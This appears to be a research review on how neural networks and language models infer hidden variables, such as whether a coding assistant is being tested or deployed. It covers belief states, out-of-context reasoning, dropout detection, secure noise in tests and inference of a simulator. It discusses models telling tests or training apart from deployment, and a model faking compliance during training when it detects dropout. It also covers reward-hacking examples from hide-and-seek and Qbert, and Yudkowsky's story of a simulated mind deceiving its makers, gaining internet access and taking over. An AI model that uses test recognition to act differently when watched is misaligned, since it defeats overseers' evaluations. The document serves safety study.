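It is a little surprising that a transformer does this, because it can reread its whole context at every step and could work things out afresh. A recurrent network passes only a fixed number of values from one step to the next, so it must keep in them whatever will matter later. Shai and colleagues also point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly, but linear regression does not recover the belief states from it. The result therefore reflects what training tends to produce, since optimal prediction alone does not guarantee it.

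The experiments were small, with three to five hidden states and an alphabet of two or three symbols. They showed that the information was present, but not that the network used it.

### From toy processes to language models

The update formula works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so it was unclear how a transformer could follow the formula. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined networks trained on Mess3 and found that attention, the component that lets each position draw on earlier ones, adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In one network, the weight of a symbol's correction fell to about 55 percent of its previous value with each further step back. Adding the corrections separately ignores how the symbols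 interact, so it produces a distorted fractal, which the rest of the network reshapes into nearly the correct one.

Infinitely many generators would produce the same data, which raises the question of which one a network's beliefs are about. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Some of these sequences have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory, although the data and the computers were ordinary. In both transformers and recurrent networks, the activations matched beliefs about the compact description, although the training never gave them that description.

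So these networks seem to find the most compact description of the statistics, whatever process produced them. The theory allows no more than this, because two observationally equivalent generators yield the same distribution of training data. A network trained on the output of one has no way to represent which generator produced it.

Real data also have many hidden causes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in a token showed that it had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, with a separate subspace for each process. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, the networks still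 treated them as separate at first, which made them less accurate, and added the missing dimensions only later in training.

If a language model treats its regime as one such part, it might track the regime separately from the topic or the programming language. It might also be slow to learn that some combination of topic and language occurs only in tests. Nobody has tested this with the regime as the hidden variable, and the five processes were synthetic.

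The best evidence from full-sized language models is in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 were probably new to the language models. Each language model had to infer the process from the context alone. Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regressions recovered the correct beliefs from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

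They also tested whether the models used the beliefs by changing the activations to install a different one. The model's forecast changed to the one that the installed belief implied. Installing a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief contains the forecast it implies, so editing the belief also edits the forecast, and they could not establish that the extra information affected predictions beyond the next letter.

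There are other reasons for caution. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that are fairly predictable and have distinctive belief patterns. Regressions on sequences with no long-range structure also reached surprisingly high scores, although the real process tended to outscore them by more where the theory predicted a larger gap. And the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, held more information in its activations than it used in its output forecasts, which were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks at the last four or so letters.

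Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden variable to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the variable, which had eight values, shifted the model's internal activations in one of eight directions. The variable usually kept the same value for about 20 tokens, then moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. The text looked natural, and each token carried only about a tenth of a bit of evidence about the variable. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents.

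A regression on that network's activations picked the correct value 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model. The match to the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate (R² = 0.49). A second network, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any value at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the nudges and a smaller part from knowing how the variable moves. This is perhaps the most relevant of the experiments for an agent trying to infer its regime, because it shows that a network trained only for prediction can pick up a faint, persistent influence on otherwise ordinary text.

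The planted variable was still artificial. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states that had formed on their own in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, as it read web text. Levinson found 13 groups of internal features whose activity could represent a belief over three or four alternatives. In five of these groups, but in none of three randomly assembled ones, the full set of proportions across the alternatives predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also passed a test in which Levinson pushed the model toward one alternative and had an evaluator check the text it then wrote. That group seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. But the evaluator could not reliably recognise one of the three alternatives, and one of the random groups scored nearly as well on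 the test. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

The findings extend beyond toy networks, but mostly in cases where researchers supplied the hidden variable themselves. There is little evidence that they hold for the variables that govern ordinary text.

### Noise from a secure generator

No learner can distinguish observationally equivalent structures. Some other structures differ in ways that only a learner with enough computing time could detect. Suppose a testing team simulates an engineer and uses a pseudorandom generator to produce the random delays between keystrokes. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. In deployment, the delays contain real noise. The assistant sees a long string of bits in either case.

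Say that the seed has 256 bits and the rest of the generator's program has 5,000 (an invented figure). Under the universal prior, the hypothesis that this program is running with this particular seed starts with a weight of about 2^(−5,256), and it predicts every bit with certainty. The hypothesis of pure noise has a short program but gives any particular string of n bits a probability of only 2^(−n). Leaving out the few bits needed to describe pure noise, the odds after n bits are

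generator : noise = 2^(n − 5,256) : 1.

The odds are even after 5,256 bits (657 bytes), and 20 bits later they are about a million to one in favor of a simulation. A learner with unlimited computing time would therefore detect the simulation soon after the data became longer than the program and seed combined.

A learner with realistic computing time would never do so. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition that a generator is secure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Equivalently, no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Strictly, both conditions describe what happens as seeds get longer. For a fixed seed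 of 256 bits, the obstacle is the number of possible seeds, about 10^77. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator contains nearly one bit of randomness per bit for an efficient observer, although its true information content is only the length of the seed. The output also contains almost no structure that such an observer could learn. More data does not help, because each new bit is as hard to predict as the ones before it.

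The two sources of delays are nevertheless almost as different as two processes can be. For strings of 10,000 bits, the generator can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^10,000 possibilities, so the total variation distance between its output and pure noise is almost exactly 1. That distance measures how well the best possible guesser could tell them apart, and no efficient guesser comes close. If the delays were the only difference, a test that is almost perfectly recognisable in principle would therefore be safe from recognition in practice.

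The argument assumes that secure generators exist, which requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography makes the same assumption. The argument also assumes that the testers use the generator properly. If they start every test from the same seed, the delays repeat, and a model trained on them could recognise them without breaking any cryptography.

Computational limits also matter outside cryptography. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* notes that an efficient algorithm can check whether two given hidden Markov models are equivalent. But *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* proves hardness results for finding the right model, even when there are only two symbols.

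A learner with limited computing time may also find structure that is not written into the generator's program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing time could calculate every future grid from the rules. One with less time does better to learn which shapes travel across the grid and what happens when they collide, even though the rules cover only single cells and their neighbours.

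## What a trained model picks up about its own training

The belief states in the last section concerned the hidden cause of a single sequence. A language model learns from many separate documents, which together can imply a fact that none of them contains. If a model can work out such facts during training, the coding assistant may begin its first session knowing things about its developers' tests that nobody wrote down.

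### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. The training documents give indirect evidence about a hidden fact, and the model must later state or use that fact without any of those documents in its context. Berglund and colleagues had tested an easier task, since their documents stated each fact outright and the model only had to combine the facts.

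In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small set of documents) on distances between "City 50337" and cities such as Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but this fact was in none of the documents. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, because a short distance to a nearby city could have revealed the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the model named the correct city 56 percent of the time. It also assigned 57 percent probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

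The five tasks hid different kinds of fact:

| Task | What one training document contained | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from an unnamed city to a known one | Which city it is | Right name 56 percent of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a labelled coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but answers leaned the right way |
| Functions | An input and output of a labelled function | The formula | Correct code for most simple formulas, trouble with those that multiply and then add |
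| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no label | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of some labelled 0-or-1 variables is odd | The value of each variable | 80 percent probability on the correct values |

The coin task shows how little evidence each document can contain. If a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, one flip yields on average about 0.04 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the figure is 70 percent. The researchers calculated that a learner needs at least 122 flips to tell these two coins apart with 90 percent confidence. The models often gave wrong answers when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin gave that figure more probability than those trained on the 70 percent coin did. The researchers could use this difference alone to identify which coin a model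 had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

The model did badly on the mixture task, perhaps because it had no label to indicate that there was something to identify. Inferring a regime poses the same problem. Suppose the edit histories in all the coding assistant's training sessions began on the same day. No label like "City 50337" would connect those sessions, so the assistant would have to notice the pattern and form the category itself.

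GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Models have improved a lot since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's context instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did worse than with fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity problems. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, since a model that recalled its training documents only when questioned would have faced the same problem as one that had them in its context. But the comparison favoured fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers did not let the model write out its reasoning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*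 (2025) found the opposite for made-up syllogisms and reversed statements, where models drew more correct conclusions from facts in their context than from fine-tuning on them.

### From behaviour to its explanation

To recognise a test, the coding assistant has to reason from the folder in front of it to an explanation it read about in training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studies this kind of inference. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained.

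The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, with 300 questions and answers for each. Pangolin, from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, answers in German. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", and always wrongly. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without an earlier conversation. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, the German replies favoured Pangolin by a likelihood ratio of at least about 5.4.

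That was the only success in six attempts. GPT-4o did not identify Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing vowel-heavy replies than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl over seven rounds, using more vowel words in each round. A copy already trained on the chatbot descriptions reached 50 percent vowel words after four rounds, while a copy without that training took all seven. The copy trained on the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this faded as training went on, possibly because the model was forgetting the descriptions. The result suggests that training a model on text about a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to train. Imran and colleagues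 ask whether text about flawed scoring rules could likewise help a model learn to exploit them.

### Describing a trained habit

Models can also report habits that training gave them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented agents. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. The researchers randomly set how much each agent cared about each feature, and the training data showed only the choices. In new sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for an agent such as Macbeth. The answers correlated with the weights revealed by the models' own choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models' answers, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not account for the result.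 Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three experiments designed by Jan Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning open models to prefer risky gambles, write insecure code, or manoeuvre a conversation partner into saying a secret word. The models were not trained to describe these habits, but all of their answers about risk reflected the trained habit, as did 85 percent of those about code and 56 to 66 percent of those about the secret word.

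Bozoukov and colleagues got these results by training only a tiny add-on to a single layer of the network. They could replace the add-on with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's activations, and get nearly the same answers. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against a general faculty of self-knowledge.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning pushes a model's activations towards a concept it already represents, such as risk. The same push makes the model choose risky gambles and describe itself as risky. When they trained a model to be cautious, the words closest to the learned vector included "lowering" and "cautious", along with words for "reduce" in several other languages. On this account, the model can describe itself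 this way without examining itself. Plunkett and colleagues likewise allow that training a preference may, as a side effect, train the tendency to report it.

Training leaves traces of its order as well. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off a network's activations. It could tell names in the first set from names in the last more than 90 percent of the time, including names on which the probe had not trained. After 30 further passes through all six sets shuffled together, accuracy was still about 63 percent, against 50 for guessing. In a version with two sets, the model itself could name the right one 79.8 percent of the time, but only after extra training on that question. (Telling past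 news from future news is a different ability, which a later section covers.)

### A mark of training outside the text

All the evidence so far reached the model as text, but dropout could provide another kind. This training technique sets a random share of a network's activations to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any few of them. Developers switch it off for deployment. Two sessions with identical text would therefore differ inside the network if one took place in training with dropout and the other in deployment. A model that can detect dropout observes more than text, so for that model the two sessions would not be observationally equivalent in the last section's sense.

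A model that detected dropout could infer that it was in training, but it could not use dropout to distinguish a test from deployment, because developers normally switch dropout off for both.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect these disturbances. They took eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and, for one sentence in a prompt, either applied dropout to the activations or added Gaussian noise (small random numbers from a bell curve).

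When the researchers asked which of two sentences they had disturbed, every model was about 80 percent accurate or better at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100 percent. To check whether the disturbance drew the models towards that sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered at least 95 percent of these correctly over the range of strengths used from then on.

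Models were given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the top of the range, most models reported dropout at least 66 percent of the time and noise at least 95.9 percent of the time.

Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate on both types as the disturbance got stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "dropout", and it answered "noise" only 14.5 percent of the time even when the noise was strongest. When the researchers replaced the labels with "masking" and "jitter", most of the bias disappeared, and the model identified noise up to 86.7 percent of the time. None of 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The two Qwen models also learned less well from examples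 with the labels swapped. They seem to have connected the disturbance with what they had read about it, although according to their developers' reports they were never trained with either type.

That last fact also limits what the study can show about real training runs. A network that has always run with dropout might become very good at recognising it, or might treat it as normal. The researchers disturbed one sentence among undisturbed text and asked the models about it directly, whereas in training the disturbance would affect everything and usually nobody would ask. The study did not test whether detecting the disturbance would change how the models act. Many recent models are also trained without dropout, although Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses it.

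Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained with dropout would have an incentive to use the signal. If it disagreed with its trainers, it could give the answer they wanted in training, to avoid a change to its weights, and its own answer in deployment. But if dropout is on throughout training, training never rewards the model for behaving differently when it is off. The model would have to reason its way to this strategy from what it has read about how developers use dropout. Developers can remove the signal by training without dropout, which is much easier than making a test look real.

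### From one planted fact to many conflicting ones

Most of these experiments may be poor evidence about real training, because the researchers planted a single fact or habit, repeated the evidence for it many times and included nothing that contradicted it. Real training data contain many weak, conflicting hints about how developers test models. Some papers describe benchmarks that nobody uses any more, and working engineers sometimes use the same placeholder paths as testers. Treutlein and colleagues themselves thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show the ability where it mattered for safety, though they said the variety of ordinary training data might help models show it.

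Part of the objection is clearly right, because narrow fine-tuning has unusually strong effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned to have an odd belief or habit. The change in a model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace, but in some cases the model then learned the belief or habit less well. Out-of-context reasoning can also depend on details of the training method. When Wang and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks on another model, fine-tuning every layer produced almost none, while fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked better.

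*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how models handle conflicting evidence by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution about 49 percent. The correct solution had a slight advantage over a false rule of another kind, but Krestnikov could not establish why. So if web pages made random mistakes about how laboratories test models, the mistakes might partly cancel out, but a consistent myth could survive. *Generalization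 or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion from fine-tuning experiments. It found that models link facts that occur together whether or not one causes the other, so the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and false ones.

The most direct evidence suggests that models know little about habits nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at only 0.04 on average. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were not detectably better at this than small ones. Plunkett and colleagues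 had found correlations of 0.40 and 0.46 for preferences they had not trained, but those involved choices such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick, where common sense could help a model both make the choice and report its preferences.

Other evidence suggests that weak hints are not the main obstacle. The coin models combined more than a hundred flips, and Jerpelea's small transformer picked up a planted variable from about a tenth of a bit per token. In both cases, though, the researchers had planted only one variable, with no competing explanation of it. For models trained on ordinary data, Fornasiere and colleagues quote a June 2026 report in which Anthropic writes that its models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Those models may have inferred the difference from scattered hints or just read about it.

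Blandfort and Pawar's result is also only a limited obstacle to recognising a regime. To identify a test, the coding assistant mainly needs to know how laboratories test coding assistants in general, and the models in that study seemed to have general knowledge about AI systems. They lacked knowledge specific to themselves, which the assistant would need mainly to set its prior.

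## Working out a simulator from inside the simulation

A coding assistant can recognise a test partly because its training data include what people have written about tests. A reasoner without such descriptions would have to infer anything about its makers from its observations alone. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that this would be much easier than most people assume.

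The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People record the changes as bits, and after a month and a half they have 4,194,304 of them. The sequence nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, so they lay it out as a grid. After years of study, the two main theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits settle the question, because they fit small movements of the objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted.

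Humanity eventually concludes that its universe is a simulation running on a computer in the senders' world. It learns how the senders think, hides its own intelligence, talks them into giving it internet access and takes over. This takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the senders. Humanity stands for a fast AI and the senders for its developers.

The story's argument has two main premises. One is that observations carry far more information than people extract from them. The other is that a good enough reasoner can invent the right hypotheses without having met anything similar, and needs few observations to choose among them. Yudkowsky accepts a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks no scientist has come anywhere near it. In his boldest example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple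 on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Suppose the camera takes one frame per second, and in the first three frames the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 metres. It fell 5 metres in the first second and 15 in the next. The difference between those two numbers, called the second difference, is 10. A reasoner might guess that the second difference will stay at 10, which would mean the apple's acceleration is constant.

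But the three frames have not tested this guess, because some parabola would fit any three distances. The first test is the fourth frame, where constant acceleration predicts 45 metres. The formula 5t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2) also gives the first three distances, but predicts 51 for the fourth. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story avoid this problem by showing new students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and judging their theories by how well they predict the other 224.

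The evidence from each frame can be measured in bits. Under the universal prior, a law that is k bits longer than its rival needs a likelihood ratio of 2^k from the data to become equally probable. Suppose the law of constant acceleration is 20 bits longer than a vaguer rival, which spreads its probability evenly over 64 rows of pixels. Each time the apple appears in the row that constant acceleration predicted, that law gains 6 bits on its rival, because 64 is 2^6. After four correct predictions, it is the more probable law.

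One uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes up more than seven million bits, and the basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. But as Yudkowsky himself notes, a bit carries no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with, so the picture may provide less evidence about those laws than its bit count suggests.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal found very few useful bits of information in a video of a falling apple. Once a reasoner has established that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Under Newton's law of gravity, all masses attract each other, but the video seems to count against this because two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, they attract each other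 with a force of between two and three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. To accept Newton's law, the reasoner would have to suppose that there is an enormous mass outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Astronomical observations provided the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton. Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and light bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the edge of the sun. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little to move it by a pixel. The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories unchanged from the prior.

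Yudkowsky's defenders accept this and argue that if the frames don't favour Newton either, the ranking depends only on which theory is simpler, and Einstein's equations may be very short for a mind used to curved geometry. Critics answer that those equations look natural only to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which the frames show. The spaceship gives the defenders some support, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed box cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. But that idea depends on different things falling at the same rate, which a single apple cannot show.

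A weaker claim still holds. A reasoner that considers every short theory will have general relativity on its list, but the theory would have been there before the reasoner saw the first frame.

### Structure without meaning

Other critics think the problem arises earlier, when the reasoner tries to work out what its data represent. One of them gave the example of a megabyte of telemetry, the readings that a machine sends back about itself. An ordinary compression program can shrink the file, so it has structure. A reader may notice that four bytes in every twenty change only slowly. But those bytes might record a temperature or a distance, or they might be raw counts from a sensor, which can't be interpreted without a calibration table that is not in the file.

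One reply is that regularities can reveal more than this. If a file stores a picture as one long row of numbers, a reader can try every possible width and keep the one that makes neighbouring pixels most alike. The critic pointed out that a picture and its mirror image do equally well on this test. The objection is correct, but a reasoner whose only mistake was to swap left and right would still know a great deal.

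In 2022 a member of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's story, posted a file as if it were an alien message and asked readers to find the program that had generated it. They did so within two days. The member then posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, and explained that the first had been too easy because it used a standard format for storing numbers and each number was a simple function of two earlier ones. The new program was about as short but took nearly ten minutes to run, so every guess was slow to check, and the member expected nobody to solve it. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time would find both puzzles equally easy. The numbers in both puzzles did not stand for anything, so readers only had to find the program.

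An art project came closer to the story. The artist Daniela de Paulis and her collaborators had a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmit a simulated alien message, which three observatories on Earth picked up. The European Space Agency reports that a father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, sent in the solution, an image of five amino acids, in June 2024 after running simulations for days. But Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars* notes that people still disagreed about what the message meant. Even recognising the amino acids took knowledge of chemistry that was not in the signal.

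A learner can make sense of data when it can connect them to something it already knows or can do. Engineers decoding an unknown file format usually have the software that writes it, so they can enter a known value, such as a date, and see which bytes change. The coding assistant can experiment this way too, and it has probably read the manuals for many of the machines that produce telemetry. The critics' example is therefore a much weaker argument against a language model than against the webcam.

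### Traces of a simulator

titotal's essay showed readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass and invited them to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from the two. The trick was that both pictures were computer graphics, and the code behind them contained neither Einstein's theory of gravity nor Newton's. A reasoner that deduced either theory would have been wrong about the world that produced its data, and might have done better to look for signs of the software.

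There is some reason to expect such signs. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?*, a 2022 survey of the physics, points out that a programmer outside our universe would also have limited computing resources.The survey treats this as a constraint on any simulation, whoever runs it. A programmer trying to save resources might store positions to a limited number of digits, place everything on a grid, or fill in details only when somebody looks. The first shortcut would create a smallest possible distance. The second would make some directions in space different from others, and the third might produce a detail that changes between one look and the next. (A perfect simulation would leave no trace, because it would be observationally equivalent to the real thing.)

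Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, worked out how a simulation run on a grid would look from inside. Physicists already simulate regions of space a few times the width of a proton by replacing continuous space and time with a lattice of points. The three physicists assumed that someone is simulating our universe in the same way, on a classical computer with a cubic lattice. They also assumed an early, less computationally demanding version of the method, without the corrections that physicists now use to reduce errors from the lattice.

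In ordinary physics, a particle's energy depends on the size of its momentum but not on its direction. On a cubic lattice it depends on both, because the lattice does not look the same along an edge as along a diagonal. The effect is tiny for most particles and grows as a particle's wavelength approaches the lattice spacing. The spacing also sets a maximum energy, so the best place to look is in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known.

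Cosmic rays become much rarer at energies of around 10^20 electronvolts. The usual explanation is that protons above this energy lose energy in collisions with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. The spacing of any lattice of this kind must be no more than about 10^−27 metres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton, because a coarser lattice would have cut off the cosmic rays at lower energies than those observed. If the spacing is close to this limit and the lattice causes the cut-off, the most energetic cosmic rays should be spread unevenly across the sky in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

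The same study shows how easily a simulation can seem to explain an anomaly. In 2012 the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, disagreed with the theoretical prediction. A lattice could account for the difference, but only if its spacing were nearly 3,000 times larger than cosmic-ray observations allow. Beane and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the energy of empty space might be a rounding error from someone entering zero with too little precision. Nobody can currently test that idea, so it gives no reason to believe in a simulation.

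Finding no cubic pattern would rule out only coarse cubic lattices. If the lattice were much finer, collisions with microwave radiation would cut off the cosmic rays before the lattice did, hiding the pattern. The physicists themselves think that only the very earliest simulations would lack the corrections they left out of their analysis. Suppose someone gives a tenth of their belief in a simulation to lattices coarse enough to have been detected by now. Finding no pattern removes that tenth, which multiplies their odds of a simulation by 0.9.

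A cubic pattern would be much stronger evidence, but it would support a lattice more than a simulation, since space could be grainy without anyone having programmed it. To use the pattern as evidence for a programmer, physicists would need to know how often such patterns occur in universes that nobody simulates, and they have only one universe to examine. The coding assistant is in a better position because its training data describe many real databases. If the customer database in its session returns the same twenty rows for every query, the assistant can compare this with how databases normally behave.

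Learning agents often find and use faults in simulators. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The software let agents propel themselves even when they were not touching the floor, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A year earlier, researchers at the University of Freiburg had trained an agent on the arcade game Qbert. It learned to complete the first level and then make a series of apparently random jumps, which stopped the game from moving on and earned it a huge number of points.

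Neither agent needed to know that it was in a simulation. Training reinforced box riding because it helped the seekers win, and the same training would have done so in a world where boxes really moved like that. To recognise the trick as a fault, an agent would need some idea of how boxes behave elsewhere. Exploiting a bug in a test is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model has recognised the test. A model can also recognise a test that has no bug to exploit.

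### Simulators that want to be believed

The simulators considered so far had no particular interest in what the learner believed. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described simulators who would produce a learner's observations to influence the learner. His argument concerns an ideal learner that uses the universal prior. Mark Xu later expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

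Suppose the learner is predicting what a certain person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off that person's keystrokes. Another simulates a different, simpler universe, where intelligent beings evolve, work out what the person will type, and write it where the program reads its output. The two programs make the same predictions for years. Then an important decision comes up, and the beings write a false prediction that will push the decision their way. If their program is about as short as the first, the learner will give the false prediction about as much weight as the true one.

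One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later stops doing so must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, as was true of the change of rules at step T. Xu replies that this program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the deception follows from what the inhabitants want. The deception therefore adds nothing to the program's length beyond what is needed to specify the universe.

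A universe may also take few bytes to specify. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, whose rules take as little as four to six bytes in some programming languages. He allows eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a rule about where to read the output. The total is around 16 bytes, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The eight bytes are a guess. They can specify an arrangement of live cells in an eight-by-eight square, but nobody has shown that any pattern so small produces intelligence.

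The inhabitants would also need a reason to use a great deal of computing power on studying other universes instead of on things they value at home. Rival groups might push the same decision in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Xu answers that one especially simple universe may outweigh the others, and that influence over many universes might be worth the computing power. The inhabitants also don't all have to agree. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries to gain this influence, specifying one that does takes about 10 bits.

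It is harder for the inhabitants to find out where to write. The program reads its output from some part of their universe, but they can't observe which part because reading leaves no mark. Xu suggests they would guess. Short programs read from places that are easy to describe, such as a cell that was alive at the start, and the inhabitants could write the same message in many such places at once. One critic finds this implausible. If the inhabitants believe their world matters only because its output has matched someone's data so far, the safest way to keep matching is to change nothing, since an attempt at deception might end their simulation.

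### Can the inhabitants predict the predictor?

Another objection is that no program can compute the universal prior. A universe simulated by a program therefore cannot contain anyone who uses the prior, and its inhabitants cannot calculate what the prior would predict. They can study only people who use some workable approximation. But anyone who wants an approximation for practical purposes will favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates billions of years of irrelevant history before life appears is extremely slow. So the inhabitants may have very little influence over the approximations they can study, even if they can influence the ideal prior.

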